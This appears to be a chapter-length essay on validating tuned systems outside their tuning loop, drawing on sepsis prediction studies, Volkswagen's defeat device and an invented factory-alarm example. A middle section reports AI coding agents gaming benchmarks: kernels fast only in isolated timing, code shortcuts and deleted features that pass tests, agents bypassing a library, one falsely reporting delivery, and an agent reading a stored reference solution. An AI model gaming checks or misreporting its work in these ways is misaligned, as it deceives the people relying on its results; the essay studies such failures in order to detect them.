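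Singh attributes the gap between the two AUROC figures to Epic's labels. Epic used billing codes to decide who had sepsis, although hospitals bill differently, and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. The model therefore learned to predict which cases of sepsis doctors would notice, and when. Epic developed and validated the model on 405,000 patient encounters, but more data with the same labels would have had the same fault. Singh adds that Epic's definition of sepsis is less useful to hospitals but doesn't make the company's analysis wrong.

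Epic disputed the study. Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that the company called the set-up hypothetical and said the low threshold suited a rapid response team but not ordinary ward staff. Epic also argued that the model would have found 183 patients whom doctors might otherwise have missed. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic’s Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that Epic cited a 4% reduction in deaths associated with its system in a sample of 11,500 patients.

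The AUROC measures performance across every threshold. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms, but it would also have caught fewer than a third of the cases. A threshold of 6 was within Epic's recommended range, and in Michigan Medicine's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*, Singh said the hospital used it for its own alerts. The reduction in deaths would be better evidence for the model if it came from a randomised trial, because other changes in care can also lower mortality.

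### Learning from the doctors

The 2021 study changed the hospital, the definition of sepsis and the timing of the scores all at once, so it can't show how much each contributed to the lower AUROC. A later Michigan study isolated the timing. It covered 77,000 adults at the same hospital, nearly 5% of whom had sepsis, and changed only which of the model's scores counted. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) gives these results:

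| Scores included | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The whole hospital stay | 0.87 |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 |
| Before a doctor ordered a blood culture | 0.53 |

The first figure is high enough to sell a product, and the last is close to chance. Jenna Wiens, one of the researchers, suspects that some of the model's inputs reflect the doctors' own suspicions. A patient usually gets a blood culture or antibiotics because someone already thinks an infection is likely. A pump alarm that used the crew's work orders as an input would have the same problem, because it would be very good at detecting faults the crew already knew about.

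This can happen without anyone cheating. Epic fitted a statistical model to labels that measured the wrong thing, and the model scored well against them. The Michigan researchers exposed the misspecified score by checking whether each warning came early enough to be useful.

Results for this version also varied widely between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUROCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83 in external validations. The model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) found a recall of 14.7% and a median warning time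 of zero minutes in two county emergency departments.

### The second version

In 2022, Epic released a new version of its sepsis prediction model that each hospital can tune on its own past patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested this version on 227,091 encounters at four health systems, using scores the model produced in daily use. To compare the sites, they set each site's threshold so the model caught 60% of cases.

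| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| AUROC before doctors acted | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Threshold for 60% recall | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Precision | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

The new version is clearly better than the old one, which had an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.84 and a precision of 7% to 14% on the same patients. The results now change little when the test is restricted to scores from before doctors acted. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86 for the new version, which is within the range that the outside researchers found. External validation can therefore confirm a developer's result as well as contradict it. Even so, more than 100 organisations were still using the first version in August 2025.

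The threshold row is the most important one for anyone running a tuning loop. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases, and perhaps far fewer. A threshold that works at one site needs to be checked again at the next, even when the model is good.

On Epic's advice, the researchers left out patients who met the criteria for sepsis within an hour of arrival and had no blood count yet, because the model's early scores are unreliable without one. If those patients count as missed, recall at Michigan falls from 60% to 42% (last row of the table). Leaving them out is defensible, since an early warning is of little use to someone who arrives with sepsis, but a hospital should know that it won't get a usable score for them.

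The alert burden also remains high. A hospital would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case of sepsis beginning within the next 12 hours.

The measured performance also depends on the definition of sepsis. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran the second version on 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts. For the same patients and scores, the AUROC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three standard definitions they applied. When they kept only scores from before a doctor had ordered a lactic acid test, a common step when sepsis is suspected, the 0.89 fell to 0.75. The model's performance may therefore still depend partly on doctors' actions.

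None of these studies measured whether patients did better. Trials of other sepsis alerts suggest that a warning helps only if it changes what staff do. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* summarises a trial in which researchers switched on a septic shock alert at different sites in random order. The rates of early treatment were 39.0% and 38.9%, and the alert had no material effect on shock or on the time to antibiotics. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* describes a more successful trial, with 598 emergency patients, in which the warning also went automatically to a pharmacist. The median time to antibiotics fell from 3.0 hours to 2.3. The pharmacist may account for most of the improvement, since the trial tested the warning and the pharmacist together.

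### Diesel cars on the road

In the sepsis studies, researchers changed the patients, the labels or the timing. For Volkswagen's diesel cars, the decisive change was in how emissions were measured. Regulators certified cars by running them through a fixed driving cycle on rollers in a laboratory. In 2013, researchers at West Virginia University used portable instruments to measure emissions from three diesel cars as they drove them around California.

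The organisation that paid for the work wanted to show European lawmakers that diesel cars could be clean, according to a timeline by the university's emissions centre, CAFEE (2019). The researchers weren't looking for fraud. Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014) published the results in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*. The limit for nitrogen oxides, a group of pollutants that harm the lungs, was about 0.043 grams per kilometre.

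| Car | Laboratory cycle | On the road |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.022 g/km, about half the limit | 15 to 35 times the limit |
| B | 0.016 g/km, about a third of the limit | 5 to 20 times the limit |
| C | Not tested in this laboratory | Within the limit, except about 10 times it on hills |

WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) reports that cars A and B were Volkswagens. Any number of additional cars of the same models would also have passed the same laboratory cycle.

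Higher emissions on the road than in the laboratory don't prove cheating. Daniel Carder, one of the researchers, later said in WVU Today's *WVU emissions researchers help address automotive industry and regulatory challenges* (2017) that a trip average three to four times the laboratory result would not surprise him. Cars A and B were far above that range, at roughly 14 to 70 times their own laboratory results. Several innocent explanations looked weak. None of the cars showed a fault code, and the road tests began with a warm engine, which should have kept emissions down. Car C mostly met the limit on the same kinds of road, so neither the roads nor the instruments could explain the whole gap.

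Car C's result on hills shows that driving conditions also mattered. On a long highway trip, car B averaged six times the limit but stayed within it on flat stretches under cruise control. Thompson and colleagues drew no conclusions beyond their three vehicles.

In September 2015, Volkswagen's engineers admitted that they had used a "defeat device". EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* describes this as software that recognised an emissions test and turned the full pollution controls on only during the test. Around 590,000 cars in the United States had such software. The road test had found the discrepancy, but establishing the cause took further investigation and an admission.

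### Faster kernels in real training runs

AI agents that write code for graphics chips can produce a similar discrepancy without any intent to deceive. A *kernel* is a small program that carries out one operation on such a chip, such as multiplying two tables of numbers. Engineers usually time kernels in isolation, on a fixed input, and a kernel that runs fast in that test may be slow or crash inside a real program.

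Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, used this difference as an external check on AIDE², a loop that tuned the code of an AI research agent. Over eight days, the loop tried 99 rewrites of that code, scored each resulting agent on a set of research tasks that did not involve kernels, and accepted seven of the rewrites.

The researchers then had several versions of the agent write kernels, with the isolated timing test as the score. They used these kernels in training programs for three kinds of model, one for text and two for images, giving 38 combinations of kernel and training program. They counted a combination as reward hacking if the kernel was more than 2% faster in isolation but, during training, either crashed or kept less than half of that speed-up.

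| Agent | Combinations counted as reward hacking |
|---|---|
| Starting version | 55% |
| Version accepted at step 47 | 39% |
| Final version, accepted at step 85 | 32% |
| Agent that human engineers had developed over two years | 39% |

For the starting version, more than half of the combinations were false successes that the timing test alone would have accepted. The fall from 55% to 32% is encouraging because the loop had never selected for it. But that is a fall from 21 combinations to 12, all from a single run of the loop. The final agent's lead over the human-engineered one is only three combinations, which could easily be chance.

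An agent that never makes a kernel faster has a reward-hacking rate of 0%, so a falling rate is good news only if the agent still finds real speed-ups. Engineers can't judge this from the study, because it doesn't report the average speed-up that survived in training.

Some of the failures, such as crashes, may be ordinary bugs rather than gaming. The speed-up that remains also depends on what the engineers time. If a kernel takes up a fifth of the training time and becomes twice as fast, the whole program takes 90% as long as before. That is a speed-up of only 11%, although the kernel has kept its full gain. Anyone who repeats this check should time both the kernel inside the program and the whole program.

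### Reading software that passes its tests

A real training run can reveal that a kernel is slow, but catching every shortcut in a large piece of software requires reading the code. GSO, a benchmark in which AI models try to make existing software run faster, added such a review in 2025. Its "HackDetector" gives a language model the tests, a human expert's solution, the AI's solution and a list of criteria, prompts it several times to judge whether the AI's solution is a hack, and takes the majority answer.

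Shetty and Jain (2025) report that, on average, 30% of solutions were hacks and 18% were hacks that passed the correctness tests. GSO counts a solution as a success only if it achieves at least 95% of the expert's speed-up. Many of these hacks fell short of that, which left 1% to 5%. These were enough to move OpenAI's o3 from second place to sixth once the benchmark penalised hacks.

Reading the code can reveal hacks that more test cases of the same kind might miss. One task was to speed up a program that fetches rows from a table. If the requested rows are consecutive, the program can fetch them as a block, which is about 100 times faster. Claude Sonnet 4.5's code checked for this by looking only at the first, middle and last row numbers. A request for rows 0, 1, 2, 7 and 4 passes this check, so the program returns row 3 instead of row 7. The benchmark's tests used consecutive, reversed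 and random rows, and random rows almost never pass this check. In another task, Gemini 2.5 Pro made a program faster by deleting the code that lets users save certain objects to a file, which none of the tests covered.

HackDetector is an AI judge and can be wrong. Its developers checked hundreds of its detections by hand, which would have revealed false positives but not missed hacks. The models were from 2025, so the rates are out of date.

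Reading the code can also reveal that the tested product isn't what the customer ordered. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) asked two AI agents, based on Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, to rebuild an interactive data table as a reusable library of components for other programmers' applications. A library has nothing to click on, so the 222 tests ran on a small demonstration page that was supposed to use the library.

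Each agent did nine runs. In three it had no access to the tests, and in the other six it could run them any number of times but saw only each test's name and whether it passed. The researchers then checked whether the demonstration page used the library for selecting, sorting, resizing and keyboard navigation.

| | Runs | Tests passed, out of 222 | Runs in which the page bypassed the library |
|---|---|---|---|
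| No access to the tests | 6 | 148–189 | 0 |
| Had access but never ran the tests | 1 | 161 | 0 |
| Ran the tests, Claude | 6 | 222 | 2 |
| Ran the tests, GPT | 5 | 221–222 | 5 |

In seven of the eleven runs that used the tests, the agent wrote at least one function directly into the demonstration page. The library either had its own, unused version of the function or had none. One GPT run scored 221 with a single file of 1,758 lines and no library, yet the agent reported that it had delivered the components.

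To confirm their reading of the code, the researchers disabled functions in the library and ran the tests again. A Claude run and a GPT run had both passed all 29 resizing tests. Disabling the library's resizing function broke 12 of those tests in the Claude run and none in the GPT run, so the function in the GPT library had contributed nothing to the score. Disabling each of the twelve unused functions gave the same result. This method takes little effort and works for other systems too. For example, if disabling a pump's vibration sensor leaves the alarm's score unchanged, the alarm isn't using the sensor.

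The comparison with the runs that had no tests is less direct than it appears in the table. The agents in those runs built no demonstration page, and the researchers connected each library to their own page. That page could not bypass the library, so part of the difference comes from the setup. The study also covers only one task and two agents, but it shows that a score of 221 or 222 is possible with a complete library, a largely unused one or none.

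This is specification gaming by the broader definition used here, since the score rose without serving the goal. Ma and colleagues don't call it reward hacking, because the tests were accurate and the agents never saw the test code. More tests of the same page would also have passed. A simple external check would be to discard the demonstration page and have another programmer build a new one from the library.

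Engineers can't read everything, but comparing scores across benchmarks can help them decide where to look. In *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, the AI company Poolside describes becoming suspicious when its model's score jumped on one benchmark but not on others. The agent had found the reference solution in the project's stored history. After Poolside closed that gap, it reviewed sample runs and found more hacks, some of which no fix to the benchmark could prevent.

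### Cost, noise and changed conditions

Engineers can reserve external validation for the one or two versions they might accept, because the loop can run without it. This reduces the time and expense that people usually object to. A loop may score a thousand versions overnight, while an outcome study can take months.

Validation outside the loop can also be cheaper than expected. The road tests that exposed Volkswagen were funded by an award of about $69,387, according to slides by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016). Volkswagen later agreed to pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty and another $1.5 billion in civil settlements. That comparison relies on hindsight, since most road tests won't uncover a scandal. An external check also protects people only if somebody has the authority to act on a bad result. The tests ran from March to May 2013, but Volkswagen didn't admit the cause of the excess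 emissions until September 2015, and the cars stayed on the road in the meantime.

Noise is a more serious problem for outcome checks. In the four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied, about 10% of patients with sepsis died in hospital. Suppose a better alert would reduce that to 9%. For an 80% chance of detecting a change from p to q at the usual 5% significance level, a trial needs about this many patients in each group:

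n = 7.84 × (p(1 − p) + q(1 − q))/(p − q)²

With p = 0.10 and q = 0.09, a trial would need about 13,500 patients with sepsis per group, or 27,000 in all. The four health systems together had 7,401 cases. A smaller trial that found no effect on deaths would provide little evidence about whether the alert worked.

Researchers can measure an earlier, less noisy outcome, such as the time to antibiotics, for which the pharmacist trial needed only 598 patients. This measure is also a stand-in for the goal, and a hospital could improve it by giving antibiotics to everyone. But it is closer to the goal than the AUROC because it depends on what the staff did.

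A failed external check may also reflect changed conditions rather than gaming. When the COVID-19 pandemic began, sepsis alerts jumped at 24 hospitals, even though the hospitals had fewer patients and the model hadn't changed. If an alarm fails at a new factory, the engineers shouldn't install it there, whatever the reason, but they need to know the reason to choose a remedy. A new type of sensor may require a new threshold, while bad labels require a new score.

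To find the cause, they can change one thing at a time, as the second Michigan study did. They could first score the old recordings against the technician's findings, then score the new factory's recordings against its own crew's marks. If the alarm does badly only in the first comparison, the cause is probably the old labels, and if it does badly only in the second, the cause is probably the new conditions. Running the loop's starting version through the same checks also helps, as it does with a held-out set.

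### Staged trials and fresh checks

Engineers don't have to choose between a full trial and no external check. They can start with the cheapest one and stop as soon as the system fails:

1. Score the system on stored records from another site or a later period. The second Michigan study was of this kind, and the researchers only had to retrieve scores that the model had already produced.
2. Run the system silently in its real setting. At Mass General Brigham, the sepsis model scored every patient for more than five months, but doctors never saw the results.
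3. Switch it on at a few sites in random order and compare the outcomes with those of the sites still waiting.
4. Keep measuring after the release, and go back to an earlier stage whenever somebody changes the system.

An advantage of the silent stage is that the alert can't yet influence the labels. A doctor who sees a live sepsis alert may order a culture and antibiotics. The definition of sepsis that Wong and colleagues used requires both, so the alert can help produce the label that makes it look correct. Wong and colleagues found no significant rise in recorded sepsis after the new version went live, which makes a large effect unlikely. The engineers could have the technician open the pump on a fixed schedule, so that inspections don't depend on the alarm.

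The last objection is that an external check stops being external if engineers use it repeatedly. Volkswagen is an extreme example. The laboratory cycle was supposed to test cars independently, but every manufacturer knew exactly what it involved, and Volkswagen wrote software to recognise it. A week after formally accusing the company, the EPA announced that it would add screening for defeat devices to its oversight.

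Even honest engineers can make an outside check less reliable by reusing it. If they send ten versions of the pump alarm to another factory and keep the one with the highest recall there, they are tuning on that factory's recordings. Choosing among definitions has a similar effect. A vendor that tried all three definitions of sepsis on the Mass General Brigham data and advertised only the best result could claim an AUROC of 0.94 for a model that scores 0.85 under another definition.

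The engineers should freeze the version and set the measure and pass mark before validation, and use fresh cases for each release. They can add the old cases to the suite afterwards, since these no longer provide an independent check. They will eventually run out of new factories, but they can keep using new recordings from each month, which no earlier version of the alarm could have been tuned on.

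## A worked decision: three alarms that pass the same test

In this invented example, three teams each offer a factory an alarm that has passed the same acceptance test. To pass, an alarm must detect all five incidents and sound in no more than 47 of 950 normal hours, just under 5%. An incident is an unbroken run of fault hours, and an alarm detects it by sounding at any point in the run, as under point adjustment.

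| | Alarm A | Alarm B | Alarm C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of fault hours in which it sounds | 5% | 4% | 30% |
| Share of normal hours in which it sounds | 5% | 4% | 2% |
| Length of each incident in its suite | 10 hours | 100 hours | 10 hours |
| Versions the team tried | 200 | 1 | 1 |

Alarms A and B ignore their sensors and sound at random, while C responds to faults. So far, the factory's engineers know only that all three passed the test.

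### The chance of a pass

Assume that each hour is independent of the others. As with random numbers under point adjustment, an alarm that sounds in a share q of fault hours catches an incident of L hours with probability 1 − (1 − q)^L. It catches all five incidents with probability:

(1 − (1 − q)^L)^5

The number of false alarms follows a binomial distribution. If the alarm sounds in a share r of normal hours, the chance of at most 47 false alarms is the sum, for k from 0 to 47, of:

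(950 choose k) × r^k × (1 − r)^(950 − k)

A single try passes if the alarm meets both conditions, so the last column multiplies the two before it.

| | Catches one incident | Catches all five | At most 47 false alarms | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 − 0.95^10 = 40.1% | 0.401^5 = 1.04% | 51% | 0.53% |
| B | 1 − 0.96^100 = 98.3% | 0.983^5 = 91.8% | 93.8% | 86% |
| C | 1 − 0.70^10 = 97.2% | 0.972^5 = 86.7% | over 99.9% | 87% |

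B passes about 160 times as often as A, even though it sounds less often, because its incidents are ten times as long as A's. It passes at nearly the same rate as C, the only alarm that works.

Researchers who try to predict epileptic seizures use a similar calculation. *A Generative Model to Synthesize EEG Data for Epileptic Seizure Prediction* compares its method with a random predictor that catches a seizure with probability 1 − e^(−false alarms per hour × hours in the window). For alarm A, this formula gives 1 − e^(−0.5), or 39%, close to the exact 40.1%.

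### A clock as the trivial baseline

A blind alarm is more likely to pass this gate if it sounds at regular intervals than at random, because random alarms sometimes sound twice during one incident. If faults start at times unrelated to the clock, an alarm that sounds every 20 hours catches a 10-hour incident half the time, and catches all five with probability 1/32, or 3%. When it catches all five, 45 of its 50 alarms in 1,000 hours are false, which is within the limit.

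A clock that sounds every 100 hours always passes B's suite. Each 100-hour incident contains exactly one of its alarms, so it misses none, and it gives only nine or ten false alarms over the full 1,450 hours. A pass on this suite is therefore no evidence that an alarm works. The engineers can find this out before anyone builds an alarm.

The baseline doesn't expose A, because A's suite is fairly hard for a blind alarm to pass. For C, a fair comparison is a blind alarm that sounds equally often. *Forecasting Seizures in Dogs with Naturally Occurring Epilepsy* similarly requires seizure forecasts to do significantly better than a chance predictor that spends the same total time in warning. C sounds in about 34 of its 1,000 hours, and a blind alarm that sounded at random that often would pass about 0.2% of the time.

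### Two hundred tries

A's team scored 200 independent random versions and submitted one that passed. The chance that at least one would pass was:

1 − (1 − 0.0053)^200 = 65%

On a fresh held-out set of the same kind as the suite, A's chance of passing falls back to 0.5%. B passes 86% of the time, exactly as often as it passes the suite, and C passes 87% of the time. The held-out set therefore reveals the problem with A but not the problem with B.

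Trying many versions doesn't prove that the winner is useless. Suppose one of 200 versions is as good as C and the other 199 are like A. The good version contributes 0.87 expected passes and the others together contribute 1.05, so about 45% of passes come from the good version. If the engineers test every version that passes on a held-out set, about 99% of the passes there come from the good version.

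Teams may also undercount their tries, because a single reported result can involve several choices. Eftekhar, Juffali and colleagues (2014), in *Ngram-Derived Pattern Recognition for the Detection and Prediction of Epileptic Seizures*, used one seizure from each patient to choose a threshold, a recording channel, the patterns to count and a warning time. They then tested these choices on the patient's other seizures and repeated the process with each seizure in turn. If a team instead uses the same incidents to make such choices and to report its results, every combination it considered counts as a try.

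### Fault hours against normal hours

The most direct way to tell C from the other two is to compare how often each alarm sounds in fault hours and in normal hours. B sounds in about 20 of 500 fault hours and 38 of 950 normal hours, which is 4% of each. The difference between these rates has a standard error of about 1.1 percentage points, so the engineers would probably notice a real difference of three points or more. C sounds in 30% of fault hours and 2% of normal hours.

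The engineers need new recordings for this comparison, because A's winning version had to sound in at least one hour of each incident to pass. On average, such a winner sounds in 6.2 of the suite's 50 fault hours (12%) and about 42 of its 950 normal hours (4%), so it looks almost three times as active during faults. On new recordings, both rates return to 5%.

The normal hours should also come from the same recordings as the faults. Ozbek, El-Khatib and Yang (2026), in *Recording-Aware Evaluation of Multimodal OT Intrusion Detection*, examined detectors of cyberattacks on an industrial testbed that simulates a chemical reactor. The dataset has one recording of normal operation and another with attacks. Detectors based on computer and network activity could tell the two recordings apart before the first attack began, with an AUROC of 0.944 to 0.998. When they compared attack periods with quiet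 periods from the same recording instead, the AUROC fell by 0.15 to 0.54, depending on the data source and the length of the time window. They couldn't establish why the recordings differed. If the factory recorded C's normal hours in January and its faults in June, the alarm might be detecting the change of season rather than the faults.

The same study contains a real alarm that did well for a bad reason. A detector that combined all the data sources caught 96.3% of attacks when any overlap counted. But it was also in alarm for 93% to 95% of the time outside the labelled attacks, although its threshold should have produced alarms only 1.4% of the time in normal operation. Its longest alarm lasted 3.8 hours and got credit for several attacks. When the researchers allowed each alarm to count for only one attack, the detector caught 12.3%. (Some of the alarms outside attacks may have been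 reactions to an attack's after-effects, so they weren't all clearly false.)

Kljajic, O'Toole and colleagues (2025), in *Honest and Reliable Evaluation and Expert Equivalence Testing*, point out that a seizure detector that never stops sounding catches every seizure and may register only one long false detection. The factory's limit on false-alarm hours would have ruled out that detector, but a limit on the number of separate false alarms might not have. The one-alarm-per-attack rule wouldn't help with B, because B's alarms are short and each incident gets its own alarm.

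Ozbek and colleagues also kept the detector's output fixed and moved the attacks to random times. None of 2,000 random schedules had an average score during attacks as high as the real schedule's, so the detector's output contained information about timing, even though its threshold made the alarm useless. But on synthetic data, this test also gave a positive result when scores were merely high throughout a broad period around the attacks. The engineers could apply the test to B by moving the incidents in its recordings to random times. B would catch about as many as it does at the real times.

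Rates per hour can also mislead in the other direction. Suppose C's 30% comes from sounding throughout three incidents in ten and staying silent in the other seven, perhaps because some faults barely shake the pump. It then catches 30% of incidents instead of 97% and passes the gate only 0.2% of the time. The engineers should therefore look at rates both per hour and per incident.

### In the factory

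In a field trial, A would sound about every 20 hours and B about every 25. The crew would find faults after these alarms no more often than if they had opened the pump at random times.

C could still perform poorly in the factory. In its suite, 15 of 34 alarm hours (44%) fall within an incident. If the factory has only one 10-hour incident in 1,000 hours, that share drops to 13%, and the crew may stop responding. And if a fault wrecks the pump within two hours, C warns in time in only 51% of incidents (1 − 0.7²). The gate gives full credit even for an alarm in the tenth hour, so only a different score or a trial would reveal the late warnings.

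| Check | Alarm A | Alarm B | Alarm C | What it separates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial baseline | A clock passes 3% of the time | A clock always passes | A clock passes 3% of the time | B's worthless suite from the other suite |
| Count of tries | 65% chance of a pass in 200 tries | One try | One try | A from B and C |
| Held-out set | Passes 0.5% of the time | Passes 86% | Passes 87% | A from B and C |
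| Rate in fault and normal hours, on fresh data | 5% and 5% | 4% and 4% | 30% and 2% | C from A and B |
| Field trial | Alarms unrelated to faults | Alarms unrelated to faults | Alarms related to faults, perhaps too late or too rarely right | C from A and B, and a useful C from a useless one |

The engineers should reject A and B and run C in a silent trial. They should also replace B's suite or its rule, because otherwise the next blind alarm would pass too.

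### The price of strict checks

C fails the gate 13% of the time by chance, and each added requirement makes rejection more likely. It passes the suite and two held-out sets 65% of the time. If the engineers instead require an alarm to sound in at least two hours of each incident, a 20% coverage rule of the kind used to repair point adjustment, C passes the suite only 45% of the time. This rule rejects B almost every time, but it would also reject an ideal alarm that sounds once at the start of every fault and then stays quiet.

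If the engineers reject C, the factory loses an alarm that catches 97% of incidents. They may also make matters worse by restarting the search until something passes, because every restart creates 200 more chances for an alarm like A to pass.

Military testers face the same problem. Truett (2013), in *Using Operating Characteristic (OC) Curves to Balance Cost and Risk*, considers a system that must succeed 90% of the time and is tested 50 times. The testers might allow only one or two failures so that an inadequate system is unlikely to pass. But a system that fails 5% of the time, half the permitted rate, then has a 28% chance of passing if they allow one failure and a 54% chance if they allow two.

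Truett recommends choosing two levels of performance, one that should pass and one that should fail, then calculating how many trials to run and how many failures to allow. If 90% success should pass and 80% should fail, each with at most a 10% risk of the wrong verdict, testers need 86 trials and can allow 12 failures.

For the factory, A and C can serve as the two levels:

| Rule | A passes | C passes |
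|---|---|---|
| Five of five incidents | 0.5% | 87% |
| Four of five incidents | 4.5% | 99% |
| Nine of ten incidents, with twice as many normal hours and false alarms allowed | under 0.1% | 97% |

Allowing one miss in five helps C but also lets A pass more often. Doubling the data improves both results, but if incidents come once every six weeks, the engineers may have to wait about seven months for five more incidents.

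### What an acceptance report should state

The three passes looked alike because the teams reported only that their alarms had passed. Medicine has a standard list of what to report about a diagnostic test, and most of it applies to an alarm. *The STARD reporting guideline for writing diagnostic accuracy study articles* (EQUATOR Network, 2015) includes the test's intended use, its cut-offs, a full table of results against the reference diagnosis, and the uncertainty of each estimate. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni, Liu et al., 2025) adds or changes 18 items for AI. For language models, the closest equivalent is *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members include the United States, the United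 Kingdom, Japan and the European Union.

A report on a tuned result should state:

1. **The goal and the rule.** What is the alarm for, who will respond to it, and what exactly counts as a catch? "Caught five of five incidents" means little unless the reader knows how long the incidents lasted.
2. **The accepted setting and when the team chose it.** The EQUATOR Network's guideline distinguishes cut-offs chosen in advance from exploratory ones. Ozbek and colleagues recorded a digital fingerprint of their settings before scoring each test period, which makes later changes easy to detect.
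3. **Every try.** The International Network asks evaluators to record which settings they tried, which they discarded and why. *TabBioMed* (2026), a benchmark for biomedical tables, reports both the configurations it attempted and those it successfully scored, because a limit of 100 attempts doesn't mean that every model got 100 usable tries.
4. **The data and the split.** How many independent incidents are there, where do they come from, who labelled them, and how often did anyone look at the held-out results? As a starting point, the International Network suggests using 70% to 80% of cases for tuning and 20% to 30% for the final evaluation, but it notes that absolute numbers matter more.
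5. **Exclusions and failures.** *An Executable Benchmarking Suite for Tool-Using Agents* (2026) states that it admitted 930 of 2,114 rows of results as evidence and excluded 1,184. Without the second number, a reader can't ask what happened to them.
6. **Counts and uncertainty.** The report should give the counts for hours and for incidents. An alarm that catches only 55% of incidents still has a 5% chance of catching five in a row, so five out of five is weak evidence of a high catch rate.
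7. **The best blind result** under the same rule and on the same cases.
8. **Outside checks.** *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist* asks how external data differ from the data used in development. It also asks whether the system's outputs are stored so that others can audit them.
9. **Known limits and interests**, including who paid for the test.

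For C, most of this fits in a short paragraph:

The team fixed one version of the alarm and its threshold before testing. On the suite and a held-out set together, it caught all 10 incidents, each lasting 10 hours. It sounded in 29 of 100 fault hours and 40 of 1,900 normal hours from the same recordings. The team excluded no hours and looked at the held-out result once. The best clock passes the suite's gate 3% of the time. Nobody has tested the alarm on another pump or measured whether its warnings come early enough.

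Ten out of ten incidents is still compatible with a true catch rate of about 74%, since 0.74^10 is 5%.

A team that reruns its loop every night won't have time to write a full report like this for each version. A saved log can supply most of the items automatically, so the team needs to write the rest only for a version it wants someone to accept.

### What each level of evidence permits

A report should also claim only what its evidence supports. *An Executable Benchmarking Suite for Tool-Using Agents* states which claims its data can support. Its 930 rows support claims about the benchmark itself but not a ranking of models. A separate set of 336 supports one finding about the settings it tested, but not a general claim that one method is better.

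*Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* arranges such evidence in six stages. For an alarm, the levels would be roughly these:

| Evidence | Claim it permits | Claim it doesn't yet permit |
|---|---|---|
| Best of many versions passed the suite | This version passed on these recordings | It will pass again |
| It also passed an unused held-out set | It will probably pass on similar recordings | It responds to faults |
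| On fresh data, it sounds more often in fault hours than in normal hours of the same recordings | It responds to faults, or to something that accompanies them | It works on other pumps |
| It passed on another site or a later period | It works there too | It works on live data |
| It passed a silent trial | It detects faults as they happen | The crew will respond in time |
| Sites that switched it on in random order had less damage | It reduces damage at sites like these | It will continue to do so |
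| Regular checks after release | It still works | It will work after the next change |

B reaches the second row and stops there.

A silent trial takes place in the real setting, so teams may overstate what it shows. *High Time for Pathology AI* notes that such a trial can measure accuracy on incoming cases and technical reliability, but can't directly establish that a tool saves pathologists time. A report should also explain what it means by "silent trial", because hospitals vary hugely in how they run these trials and what they measure, according to a review led by Adelaide University researchers and described in the university's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026). For C, the team should say how many incidents occurred during the trial, how soon the alarm sounded after each one began, and how the crew found the faults the alarm missed.
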